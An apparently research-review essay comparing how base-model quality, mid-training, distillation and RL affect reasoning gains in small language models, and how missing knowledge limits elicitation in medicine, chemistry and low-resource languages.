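*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared how two base models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, improved when trained with RL on Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

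Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did, and also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size. The 70B model showed these habits more often overall than the 3B Llama, though it still rarely backtracked, so the increase in size affected them less than the change of model family did.

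To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, fine-tuned Llama on a small number of them, and then ran the same RL. Llama matched or exceeded Qwen as long as the examples included backtracking. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one full of placeholder tokens, left it at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. Examples that had the right habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, which fits Kopiczko and colleagues' success with incorrect traces.

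The priming examples all came from the game, so Gandhi and colleagues ran a second experiment with general mathematical text. They selected web documents that contained the four habits and others that mostly lacked them, then had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both sets in the same format. Each set had only 8.3 million tokens. Llama again matched Qwen after further pretraining on the set with the habits, followed by RL, but it improved little when the other set was used instead.

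A small amount of training can therefore add a missing habit. But Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown partly because it needs little mathematical knowledge. Their result shows that Llama could do the arithmetic and lacked a way to search for solutions. It doesn't show that the same amount of training would be enough for competition mathematics.

A more recent experiment suggests that some models lack something even simpler. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K. The scores below are pass@2.

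| Training before RL | GSM8K after RL (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0 |
| All the usable GSM8K solutions, correct | 60.7 |
| 8 three-line sums, correct | 60.9 |
| 8 three-line sums, wrong | 69.3 |

One of the wrong examples gives the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Such examples contain no checking, backtracking or correct arithmetic, so they can only have taught the model how to lay out a response. The improvement of 25 points or more over RL alone is not noise, although the advantage of wrong sums over correct ones probably is.

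Layout alone helped here, while empty chains of thought did nothing for Llama on Countdown, probably because the tasks differ. A grade-school word problem usually takes a few steps in a fixed order, but Countdown requires trying combinations and giving up on bad ones. On either task, a model can look too weak for RL when it lacks something that a handful of examples can supply.

### Can mid-training turn a weak base into a strong one?

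*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to the same two 3B models on ordinary mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on every benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B hardly improved and got worse on GSM8K. It typically wrote a final answer straight away and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

They then put Llama through a series of mid-training runs of 20 billion tokens, each followed by the same RL, to see which data made the difference:

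- **Web text about mathematics.** One carefully refined collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro, led to large gains from RL. Another, FineMath-4plus, led to only marginal ones, and the model went back to repeating itself.
- **Long reasoning traces.** These improved the results of RL but made it unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and runaway response lengths. A better prompt and a length limit that rose in stages mostly fixed this.
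- **Instructions.** Making 1% of the mix ordinary instruction-following data helped the model to benefit from short worked solutions.

More mid-training also helped. Checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the later one scored higher after it. The extra tokens had improved the model in a way that its benchmark scores before RL didn't show.

The final recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion tokens from a mix with a higher proportion of worked problems. After RL, the 3B Llama whose second stage included long reasoning traces performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, so its size and architecture evidently hadn't held it back.

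It is harder to say whether RL was now eliciting an ability or mid-training had taught it. Long traces from DeepSeek's reasoning models made up 30% of that second stage, or about 6 billion tokens. This is large-scale distillation, done before RL and before pretraining had officially ended. The comparison is still enough to answer the question about size, because the model had 3 billion parameters throughout.

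### A threshold set by data alone

Commercial pretraining data is too large and too secret for anyone to know exactly what it contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. They set each problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needs and chose its story from templates, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

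Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on one kind of story with problems of up to 20 operations. A second kind appeared only in problems with two operations, and they varied how common these were. They then ran RL on both kinds, at all levels of difficulty. RL failed on the second kind when it made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

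This threshold can't be due to size, since every model had 100 million parameters. It is also what we would expect if coverage is what matters. The models needed to have seen the basic steps in the new setting and practiced long problems somewhere else. RL could then combine the two, even if the models had never seen long problems in the new setting. But 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, far more than the few hundred examples a cheap method uses.

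A second experiment addresses the dispute over whether RL adds anything new. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems of up to 10 operations. On problems in that range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found with real models. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, also raised pass@128 on problems harder than any in pretraining. RL on problems that were much too hard for the model worked less well. This suggests that RL can extend what a model can do if the model already solves some of the training problems occasionally.

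Mid-training made RL more productive here too. Splitting the same total compute between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The model was more reliable on moderately difficult problems when most of the compute went to mid-training, but the hardest problems benefited from more RL. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a model like Llama. The study is useful because only the data could have caused the differences.

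### DeepSeek's failures with small models

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first tried RL on a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their responses grew longer and became repetitive, but neither model improved meaningfully on AIME. RL worked once the company moved to 32B, 230B and 671B models, and DeepSeek concluded that the success of RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

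The same paper contains a counterexample. DeepSeek later ran about 10,000 updates of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, before the first public reasoning model, so it can't have learned from the long reasoning traces that later spread across the internet. Seven billion parameters were evidently enough for RL to work when the base model had been trained on the right mathematics.

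Other teams soon got better results at 7B. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, applied RL directly to four Qwen2.5 base models, using about 129,000 problems and a reward that depended only on the final answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's work, lists several more. All the runs in this table applied RL without first training the model on long traces:

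| Base model | Who ran RL | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A 7B model, not named | DeepSeek | no meaningful gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 17.9 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zero | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 43.3 |
| MiMo-7B-Base | Xiaomi | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1 |

The best 7B model beat both 32B models, and scores among the 7B models ranged from almost zero to 56%. The teams used different problems and training settings, which must account for some of that range. But two teams that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up only about seven points apart, so most of the range probably comes from differences between the base models.

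Hu and colleagues' results with even smaller models are weaker evidence against DeepSeek's conclusion than they seem. They report meaningful gains even at 0.5B, where the trained model scored 31.0% on MATH-500, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 27% for the same base model without RL. On AIME 2024, which DeepSeek used to judge its own attempts, the 0.5B model scored 1.0% and the 1.5B model 3.5%, and DeepSeek would have considered both failures.

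Claims about RL on small models also need more checking than most. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that other teams had trained with RL from the distilled 1.5B version of DeepSeek R1. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. Two others improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to the older exam.

Better RL methods may since have made up for some of the weakness of small models. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) adds a reward for longer exploration within a single response. Compared with standard RL, this improved average scores most for the smallest model, by 7.6% for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.4% for the 4B model and 2.5% for the 8B model. A small model that fails under one RL method may therefore do noticeably better under another.

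### Heavily trained small models

Some very small models now reason well after extensive training. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang et al., 2025) describes three models from Meta with 140, 360 and 950 million parameters. The largest scored 74.0% on MATH-500 and 15.5% on AIME 2024. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-1B, which is about 50% larger, scored 19.2% and 0.6%.

To show that this wasn't only due to later training, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their own models and several others on the same large collection of reasoning traces. All the models had already had some instruction tuning.

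| Starting model | Parameters | MATH after the same SFT (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135M | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 140M | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| SmolLM2 | 362M | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 359M | 19.2 | 23.8 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| OLMo-2 | 1.5B | 53.0 | 58.8 |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 949M | 57.8 | 68.5 |

At about 360 million parameters, better pretraining and mid-training data more than tripled both scores. The model at the top of the range, with 949 million parameters, beat two models over 50% larger. At 140 million parameters, the better data made almost no difference, because neither model could solve more than a few problems.

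Zhao and colleagues' full recipe took between 39,000 and 51,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $80,000 to $100,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. That is expensive next to Muennighoff and colleagues' fine-tuning of a 32B model on 1,000 examples, which took about seven GPU-hours. Pretraining and mid-training took 10 to 14 days on 128 GPUs, and fine-tuning, which made four passes through 6.2 million reasoning examples, took about two and a half days more. Zhao and colleagues present the recipe as economical because it used 4.2 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3.

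VibeThinker-1.5B seems much cheaper. According to *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), it cost less than $8,000 to develop and outscored DeepSeek R1, which has over 400 times as many parameters, on AIME 2025. The paper credits new SFT and RL methods that keep the model's solutions diverse. But at $2 per hour, $8,000 buys about 4,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of what Meta's smaller model needed. The figure almost certainly excludes the pretraining of the base model, which someone else paid for.

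Its successor, *VibeThinker-3B* (June 2026), uses the model to test how many parameters first-rate reasoning requires, and concludes that 3 billion can be enough for problems with checkable answers. The paper attributes this to better training after the base model was complete. Since the work started from one good base model, it can't show how much the same training would improve a poor one.

The elicitation threshold, measured in parameters, has clearly fallen. Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B both had synthetic reasoning traces in their training data, and two tokens are now enough to make them reason. There is much less evidence that the total compute needed to produce a good reasoner has fallen. Much of it may have just moved into earlier training, which requires trillions of tokens of pretraining and often a larger teacher model to write the traces.

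That distinction may not matter to someone who downloads a finished base model, because the developer has already paid for the training and everyone else can use cheap methods on the result. But heavy training doesn't guarantee that those methods will work on a small base model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on millions of traces, so their comparison doesn't show whether a few hundred would have brought out the same advantage.

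### What does size still buy?

The clearest comparison comes from the three MobileLLM-R1 models, which went through the same training stages on the same data. Only the base models had worked examples in the prompt, so small changes in score between the base and finished models mean little.

| Parameters | MATH-500, base (%) | MATH-500, finished (%) | GSM8K, base (%) | GSM8K, finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
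| 140M | 4.6 | 6.2 | 16.3 | 4.1 |
| 360M | 13.4 | 28.4 | 39.4 | 24.5 |
| 950M | 26.8 | 74.0 | 61.6 | 67.5 |

Training on reasoning traces raised the largest model's MATH-500 score by 47 points and the smallest's by less than two. It lowered the two smaller models' GSM8K scores by 12 and 15 points. This looks like the damage that long traces do to small models elsewhere, except that millions of examples didn't repair it. Size therefore seems to limit models below about 400 million parameters, and data has not yet removed that limit.

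Above a billion parameters, the gains from training data and model size seem to add up. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave three sizes of Llama the same mid-training, with a mix of short and long solutions in the second stage, MATH-500 scores rose by 22 to 23 points at every size. The 1B model went from 4.6% to 26.4%, the 3B model from 7.4% to 30.8% and the 8B model from 20.8% to 42.6%. The mid-trained 1B model scored higher than the original 8B model, but with the same mid-training the 8B model was still 16.2 points ahead, as it had been before. Some of the mid-training problems came from collections built around MATH and GSM8K, so these gains may not carry over fully to other kinds of problem.

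How much size matters also depends on whether the model learns from a teacher model. The next table compares Hu and colleagues' RL results with those of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled on 800,000 examples.

| Parameters | AIME 2024, RL (%) | AIME 2024, distilled (%) | MATH-500, RL (%) | MATH-500, distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.0 | – | 31.0 | – |
| 1.5B | 3.5 | 28.9 | 58.0 | 83.9 |
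| 7B | 17.9 | 55.5 | 81.4 | 92.8 |
| 14B | – | 69.7 | – | 93.9 |
| 32B | 48.1 | 72.6 | 92.2 | 94.3 |

On AIME, the distilled 1.5B model beat the 7B model trained with RL. Going from 7B to 32B added 30 points with RL and 17 with distillation, and most of the distillation gain came by 14B. Discovering good reasoning through RL seems to require more parameters than copying it through distillation. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two smallest distilled models started from mathematics specialists, which makes size look less important in the distillation columns. The 32B model in the RL columns also had an extra round of training on its hardest problems.

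With that much distillation, the model family also mattered less. DeepSeek's distilled Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, only five points behind the distilled Qwen 7B, even though no known cue gets the same base model to reason. Enough reasoning traces can evidently make up for most of what Llama's pretraining left out.

Increasing model size keeps improving scores on harder problems after the gains on easier ones have shrunk. In both sets of results, MATH-500 scores were already above 80% at 7B, while AIME scores kept rising at larger sizes. Large models also keep an advantage on questions that depend on stored facts. *VibeThinker-3B* reports a score of 70.2 on a knowledge-heavy benchmark, or 72.9 with an added technique, both clearly below the scores of the strongest large models.

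## What happens in domains the model knows little about?

Cheap elicitation works much less well when a question depends on facts the model never stored. Longer reasoning can help a model combine facts, recall ones it stored weakly and rule out wrong options, but it can't supply a missing fact. In medicine and chemistry, larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same reasoning traces. In Swahili and Telugu, a model with better coverage of the languages beat one trained to reason at length. It is hard to tell whether a fact is missing, though, because models often fail to use facts they have stored.

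### What reasoning can and can't do with facts

Answering "Which river flows through the city where Johannes Kepler died?" requires knowing that Kepler died in Regensburg and that Regensburg lies on the Danube. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently, it recalls both 81% of the time. At 30% recall per fact, it recalls both 9% of the time.

Longer reasoning can raise these odds. Writing down the first fact makes it available for the second step. Listing related facts, such as other places where Kepler lived, may help the model recall the right one. Doubling recall from 30% to 60% per fact would raise the success rate from 9% to 36%. If the question has four options, ruling out two wrong ones raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%.

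A model that never learned where Kepler died has to guess which river runs through that city. The Danube is a reasonable guess for a German astronomer and may be right, but more reasoning won't supply the missing fact.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this into a proof. They consider "arbitrary facts", whose answers are equally likely in advance and unrelated to one another, such as strangers' birthdays. Whatever a model writes depends on the true answer only through its trained parameters, and further processing can't add information that the parameters lack. With logarithms in base 2, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

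1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m,

where m is the number of possible answers and I is the information, in bits, that the trained model carries about the right one. With 1,000 possible answers and no information, every method must fail at least 90% of the time. (Pure guessing would fail 99.9% of the time, so the bound is loose.) With 5 bits of information, the minimum failure rate drops to 40%.

The proof covers long chains of thought, voting over many samples, and prompts or token cues that contain no outside information about the answer. It doesn't cover fine-tuning, which changes the parameters, but fine-tuning on a few hundred traces can add only the facts those traces contain or imply.

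### Factual questions

Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 reasoning models, all from 2025, on three sets of factual questions without access to search. They varied how long each model thought, either through its settings or by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

More reasoning rarely improved accuracy consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed. The exceptions were mostly gains from increasing reasoning that started at a low level. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, but did not improve further at high effort. Two Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA, a test of single facts, when their reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the lower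 limit had cut off their reasoning.

More thinking often produced more false answers. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly rose by about 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors came on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model first wrote that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details until it wrote that it was "fairly sure". With longer thinking, some models instead declined questions they had earlier answered wrongly. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier SimpleQA error by thinking longer, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

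These experiments mostly compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning in models that already reason. They show that additional reasoning soon stops improving recall, not that reasoning is useless for it. Zhao and colleagues note that switching reasoning on can still beat leaving it off.

### Medicine

In *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the s1 recipe to medicine. They filtered 196,000 exam and research questions for difficulty as s1 did, kept the 23,000 that DeepSeek R1 then answered correctly, and picked 1,000 of R1's traces to cover many specialties. The table gives average accuracy over ten sets of medical questions for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and accuracy on MedXpertQA, the hardest set.

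| Model | Average (%) | MedXpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, told to reason step by step | 53.4 | 13.2 |
| 7B, after 1,000 traces | 57.8 | 16.3 |
| 7B, after 23,000 traces | 60.3 | 19.8 |
| 32B, told to reason step by step | 61.0 | 14.6 |
| 32B, after 1,000 traces | 68.2 | 25.5 |

A thousand traces helped both models, so the method works outside mathematics. The average gains of four and seven points aren't comparable to LIMO's 47-point gain on AIME, because most of these medical tests are multiple choice and the models already did fairly well on them. The MedXpertQA results are more informative about thresholds, because the two models started within two points of each other and the same 1,000 traces added 11 points at 32B but only 3 at 7B.

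Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's medical knowledge. One of their examples depends on knowing whether the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 traces lacked this fact, produced the longest reasoning and got the answer wrong. The 32B model and the 7B model trained on 23,000 traces had the fact and reached the right answer quickly. This illustrates the two-fact problem, but it is one chosen example, and a 32B model is also better at reasoning, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

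Longer reasoning helped the medical models up to about 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" to make them continue helped little beyond that and sometimes made their answers worse. When asked which artery blocks the ascent of a fused kidney, one model first gave the correct artery, but when forced to continue, it generated a false fact and changed its answer.

The subject of the traces matters too. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1.1, the version of s1 trained on R1's traces, on questions from many academic subjects. On medical questions, the 32B model scored lower than before training, by as much as nearly 10 points, even in English. Raising its thinking limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 11.5 points in science and mathematics but lowered its medical score by two points.

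Even extensive practice at reasoning can fail to transfer to another domain. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) gave the same medical training, with about 40,000 questions, to the Qwen2.5-7B base model and to the Qwen 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It measured accuracy as the average over five medical benchmarks.

| Starting model | After medical SFT (%) | After SFT and RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
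| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 60.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 38.1 | 31.5 |

The distilled model was far better at mathematics but finished 28 points behind. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* suggests that heavy training on mathematics and code conflicted with the new medical material. But DeepSeek's 7B model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rather than the general model, so it may have had less medical knowledge even before distillation. Either way, a specialist model's advantage is limited to its speciality, and the smaller long-trace gap that Li and colleagues found in a mathematics specialist would not necessarily carry over to medicine.

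### Chemistry

In chemistry, the notation is also unfamiliar. Models usually read and write molecules as SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure in ordinary characters (ethanol is "CCO"). According to *Chem-R* (2025), general text such as textbooks and Wikipedia rarely conveys the rules of this notation. *Chem-R* therefore trains the model on pairs, such as a chemical name and its SMILES string, before training it to reason.

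Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) report the clearest failure of cheap elicitation in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. They asked Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction, and it got 1.2% of 5,000 test reactions right. With worked examples in the prompt, 89% of its finished responses followed the required format, but accuracy stayed between 1% and 2%, so bad formatting can't explain the result. More than half of its valid answers copied the starting material.

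They then had a much stronger model, Kimi K3, write reasoning for 40,000 training reactions while it could see the correct product. They trained two students on the same traces and let each continue learning from its own attempts:

| Student | Before (%) | After teacher traces (%) | After self-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.3 | 79.0 | 79.6 |

The larger student outscored its teacher, Kimi K3, which scored 57.4% when it couldn't see the product. The smaller student, an 8B model, almost never predicted the correct product for reactions that form heterocycles (rings containing an element other than carbon), while the larger student reached 42.7% on them after training on the same traces. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that pretraining, rather than the quality of the traces, limits the 8B model.

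The comparison doesn't isolate size, because the 27B model is also newer and had different pretraining. Its starting score also understates what it knew, since fewer than half of its responses reached an answer within the token limit. Both students' learning was also partly about how this dataset records reactions. The dataset often leaves out the reagent that drives the reaction, so a model that wasn't trained on this data may reasonably answer that nothing happens.

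Self-training mostly made the 8B model more reliable. In repeated sampling, its single-attempt accuracy rose by about 13 points, while the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only about 4 points. Telling it to think more didn't improve accuracy at any stage. But the teacher's traces were short and contained little backtracking, so the student had little practice using longer reasoning.

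FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, got further with reinforcement learning. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, describe ether0, a 24B model that beat the general models and human experts they tested on open-ended chemistry tasks. They emphasise that it needed no additional chemistry pretraining. It did need a good deal of other training:

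1. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Mistral model on 14,021 traces from DeepSeek R1, which another model had shortened. R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many of the tasks, so they kept traces with wrong answers as long as the answer was a valid molecule and the reasoning was relevant.
2. They used RL to train seven specialist models, each on a task or group of tasks.
3. They fine-tuned a single model on 186,010 of the specialists' responses, together with the original traces.
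4. They ran RL on all the tasks together, which took 384 GPUs four days.

The full set contained 640,730 problems. RL can teach a model new chemistry, which longer thinking can't, because each reward provides information about the right answer that the model's parameters may not have contained. Ether0 therefore shows that a 24B model can learn a domain after pretraining, but not that a method requiring little training could have elicited the same ability.

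Narayanan and colleagues also trained a version on the same data with the reasoning removed. Reasoning helped most when the model had to build a molecule with a given formula or set of chemical groups, where it could check each requirement as it went. It helped less with predicting reactions and had no clear benefit for completing partial SMILES strings.

Ether0 also reasoned its way around a gap in its knowledge. When asked to identify azaleatin, a plant compound, it didn't appear to have learned the name. It worked out that the compound must be a related molecule, quercetin, with an extra methyl group, called it "quercetin-C", and gave the correct structure. Chemical structures follow rules, so they are not arbitrary facts in the sense of the proof.

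### Lower-resource languages

Asking the same arithmetic question in different languages keeps the mathematics fixed and varies only how well the model knows the language. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* did this with s1.1 models from 1.5B to 32B, trained on just 1,000 English traces. It tested them on MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that translators put into ten other languages.

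Outside English, letting models think for longer helped consistently from 3B parameters upwards. Raising the limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points at 14B but only 1.8 at 1.5B. The table compares the 14B model with the instruction-tuned model it started from and with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that gives much shorter answers. The prompts for the starting model included eight worked examples in the language of the question.

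| Language | Starting model (%) | After 1,000 English traces (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 92.8 | 83.2 |
| French | 68.4 | 85.2 | 64.8 |
| Thai | 80.4 | 85.2 | 78.4 |
| Telugu | 53.2 | 59.6 | 73.2 |
| Swahili | 46.8 | 55.6 | 71.2 |

English traces improved results in every language here, but Swahili and Telugu stayed below 60%. Gemma, though slightly smaller than the reasoning model, beat it by about 15 points in those two languages and lost to it in the other three. Gemma's training evidently covered Swahili and Telugu better, and that helped more than long reasoning did.

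A further experiment with the 14B model helps locate the problem by controlling the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately:

| Question in | Reasoning in | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 94.4 |
| English | Swahili | 84.0 |
| Swahili | English | 59.6 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 44.4 |

The model's score fell by 10 points when it reasoned in Swahili about an English question, but by 35 points when the question was in Swahili, even if it reasoned in English. The main difficulty was therefore understanding the question, and later checking cannot recover a condition that the model misread at the start.

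Large-scale distillation may make this worse. DeepSeek's distilled 14B model scored 22.4% in both Swahili and Telugu, while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 40.4% and 50.8% with no examples in the prompt. The likely cause is forgetting, since the distilled model's 800,000 training samples were in English and Chinese. Training on only 1,000 samples largely avoided this problem, but mathematics benchmarks don't show this advantage of cheap methods.

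Lightly changing how a response opens may also help. Bajpai (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, found that the benefit of longer reasoning varied widely between languages in two distilled models (7B and 8B). Training the 7B model on the opening thoughts from reasoning in high-resource languages improved it, especially in underrepresented languages. Poor elicitation therefore accounts for some of the weakness in these languages, even if it doesn't account for most of it.

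### One Polish dataset, two outcomes

Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026), in *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, fine-tuned two Polish models on about 22,600 translated traces in mathematics, programming and science. They also made a lengthened version of the data, with the same questions and answers but reasoning of about 10,000 tokens instead of under 3,000. These are accuracies (%) on Polish test questions from the same source:

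| Model | Training | Maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B | none | 10.3 | 13.8 | 47.9 |
| PLLuM-8B | standard traces | 10.0 | 2.0 | 61.6 |
| PLLuM-8B | lengthened traces | 7.6 | 3.7 | 51.1 |
| Bielik-11B | none | 59.3 | 17.5 | 78.5 |
| Bielik-11B | standard traces | 57.7 | 34.6 | 82.4 |
| Bielik-11B | lengthened traces | 66.7 | 40.5 | 80.9 |

The lengthened traces raised the 11B model's maths and code scores and lowered the 8B model's. Across six tests, including reading comprehension and general instructions, the 8B model's average fell from 49% to 35%, while the 11B model's barely changed. Langner and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, but a threshold in starting strength fits the results at least as well as a threshold in size. The 8B model derives from Llama 3.1 and the 11B model from Mistral 7B, and the larger model was almost six times as accurate at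 mathematics before training, a gap that three billion extra parameters are unlikely to explain.

### Facts a model holds but doesn't use

The Polish science results don't easily fit a simple account based on missing knowledge. The weaker model gained almost 14 points from standard traces, a relative improvement of 29%, while the stronger one gained four but had less room to improve. Langner and colleagues suggest that the traces helped the 8B model use knowledge it already had. But more than half of the training examples were science questions like those in the test, so the traces may have taught some facts directly. Made-up material, such as arbitrary ciphers or lookup tables, would better show which explanation is right, because pretraining can't have covered it.

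RL provides better evidence that models can learn to use stored facts more reliably. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* measures this with a knowledge index, the percentage of steps in a model's responses that agree with textbooks. GPT-4o splits each response into steps, identifies the medical claim in each and checks it against textbook passages.

RL on the Qwen2.5-7B base model raised its index by 10.5 or 12.4 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The RL data contained only questions and final answers, with no explanations to learn facts from. In the example the paper examines, RL steered the model away from reasoning that relied on a false claim about a chemotherapy drug. If this example is typical, RL mostly made the model avoid its errors and did not give it new facts.

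This is real elicitation of knowledge, and it raises the limit on what training can achieve in medicine. But the index can also rise if a model makes fewer risky claims. SFT on medical traces, which do contain facts, raised the index slightly more, by 13.7 points.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how often a wrong answer comes from a missing fact rather than a failure to recall a stored one. Repeated sampling gives a rough indication. If a model gives the right answer in some attempts, training can make that answer more frequent, as self-training did for many of the 8B chemistry model's reactions. If it almost never does, as with heterocycles, there is little to elicit. This test is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will soon pick the right option.

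### How many facts fit in a model?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies so they could count exactly how much each model had learned. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead of facts and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

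At 2 bits per parameter, a 1B model can hold at most 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, and a 32B model can hold at most 8 gigabytes. These upper limits are for facts that training repeats many times, and the model must also store grammar, programming languages and methods of reasoning. Storing which of 1,000 possible answers is correct takes about 10 bits, plus whatever links the answer to the question.

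When a model's capacity is limited, rare facts are the first it fails to store. Training minimises the average prediction error over the whole text, so a fact that appears 10,000 times has a thousand times the influence of one that appears ten times, and storing the common fact reduces the error more. A small model may therefore store the main arteries but not which system a minor branch belongs to. A larger model can store both if its training data repeated the minor fact often enough.

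Limited capacity may also be why small models have improved so much at reasoning but not at recalling facts. If this continues, the size a model needs to reason about a medical case will keep falling, but the size it needs to store the relevant medical knowledge will not.

### Which remedies work?

The experiments tested several ways to make up for missing knowledge. The rows below use different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

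| Change | Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 to 23,000 medical traces | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Larger model, same 1,000 medical traces | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B to 32B | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 chemistry traces | Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 31.0 |
| English question instead of Swahili | s1.1, 14B | 59.6 | 94.4 |
| More thinking, with a search tool | GPT-5 mini | 41.2 | 53.0 |

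More domain traces help most when the model starts with almost no knowledge of the domain. In medicine, where the 7B model already had a fair amount, using 23 times as many traces raised its score by only 2.5 points. Moving to the 32B model raised the score by about 10 points, mostly because that model started with a higher score.

**Continued pretraining** on domain text is the most direct way to add facts, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Huang and colleagues report that earlier medical models trained this way recalled more but gained little on tests that need reasoning. One of them, MMed-8B, averaged 45.2% in their tests, below the 51.3% of an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the two models have different bases, so this doesn't show that the extra pretraining failed. Both Polish models also had continued pretraining in Polish, but the 8B model still couldn't use the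 lengthened traces.

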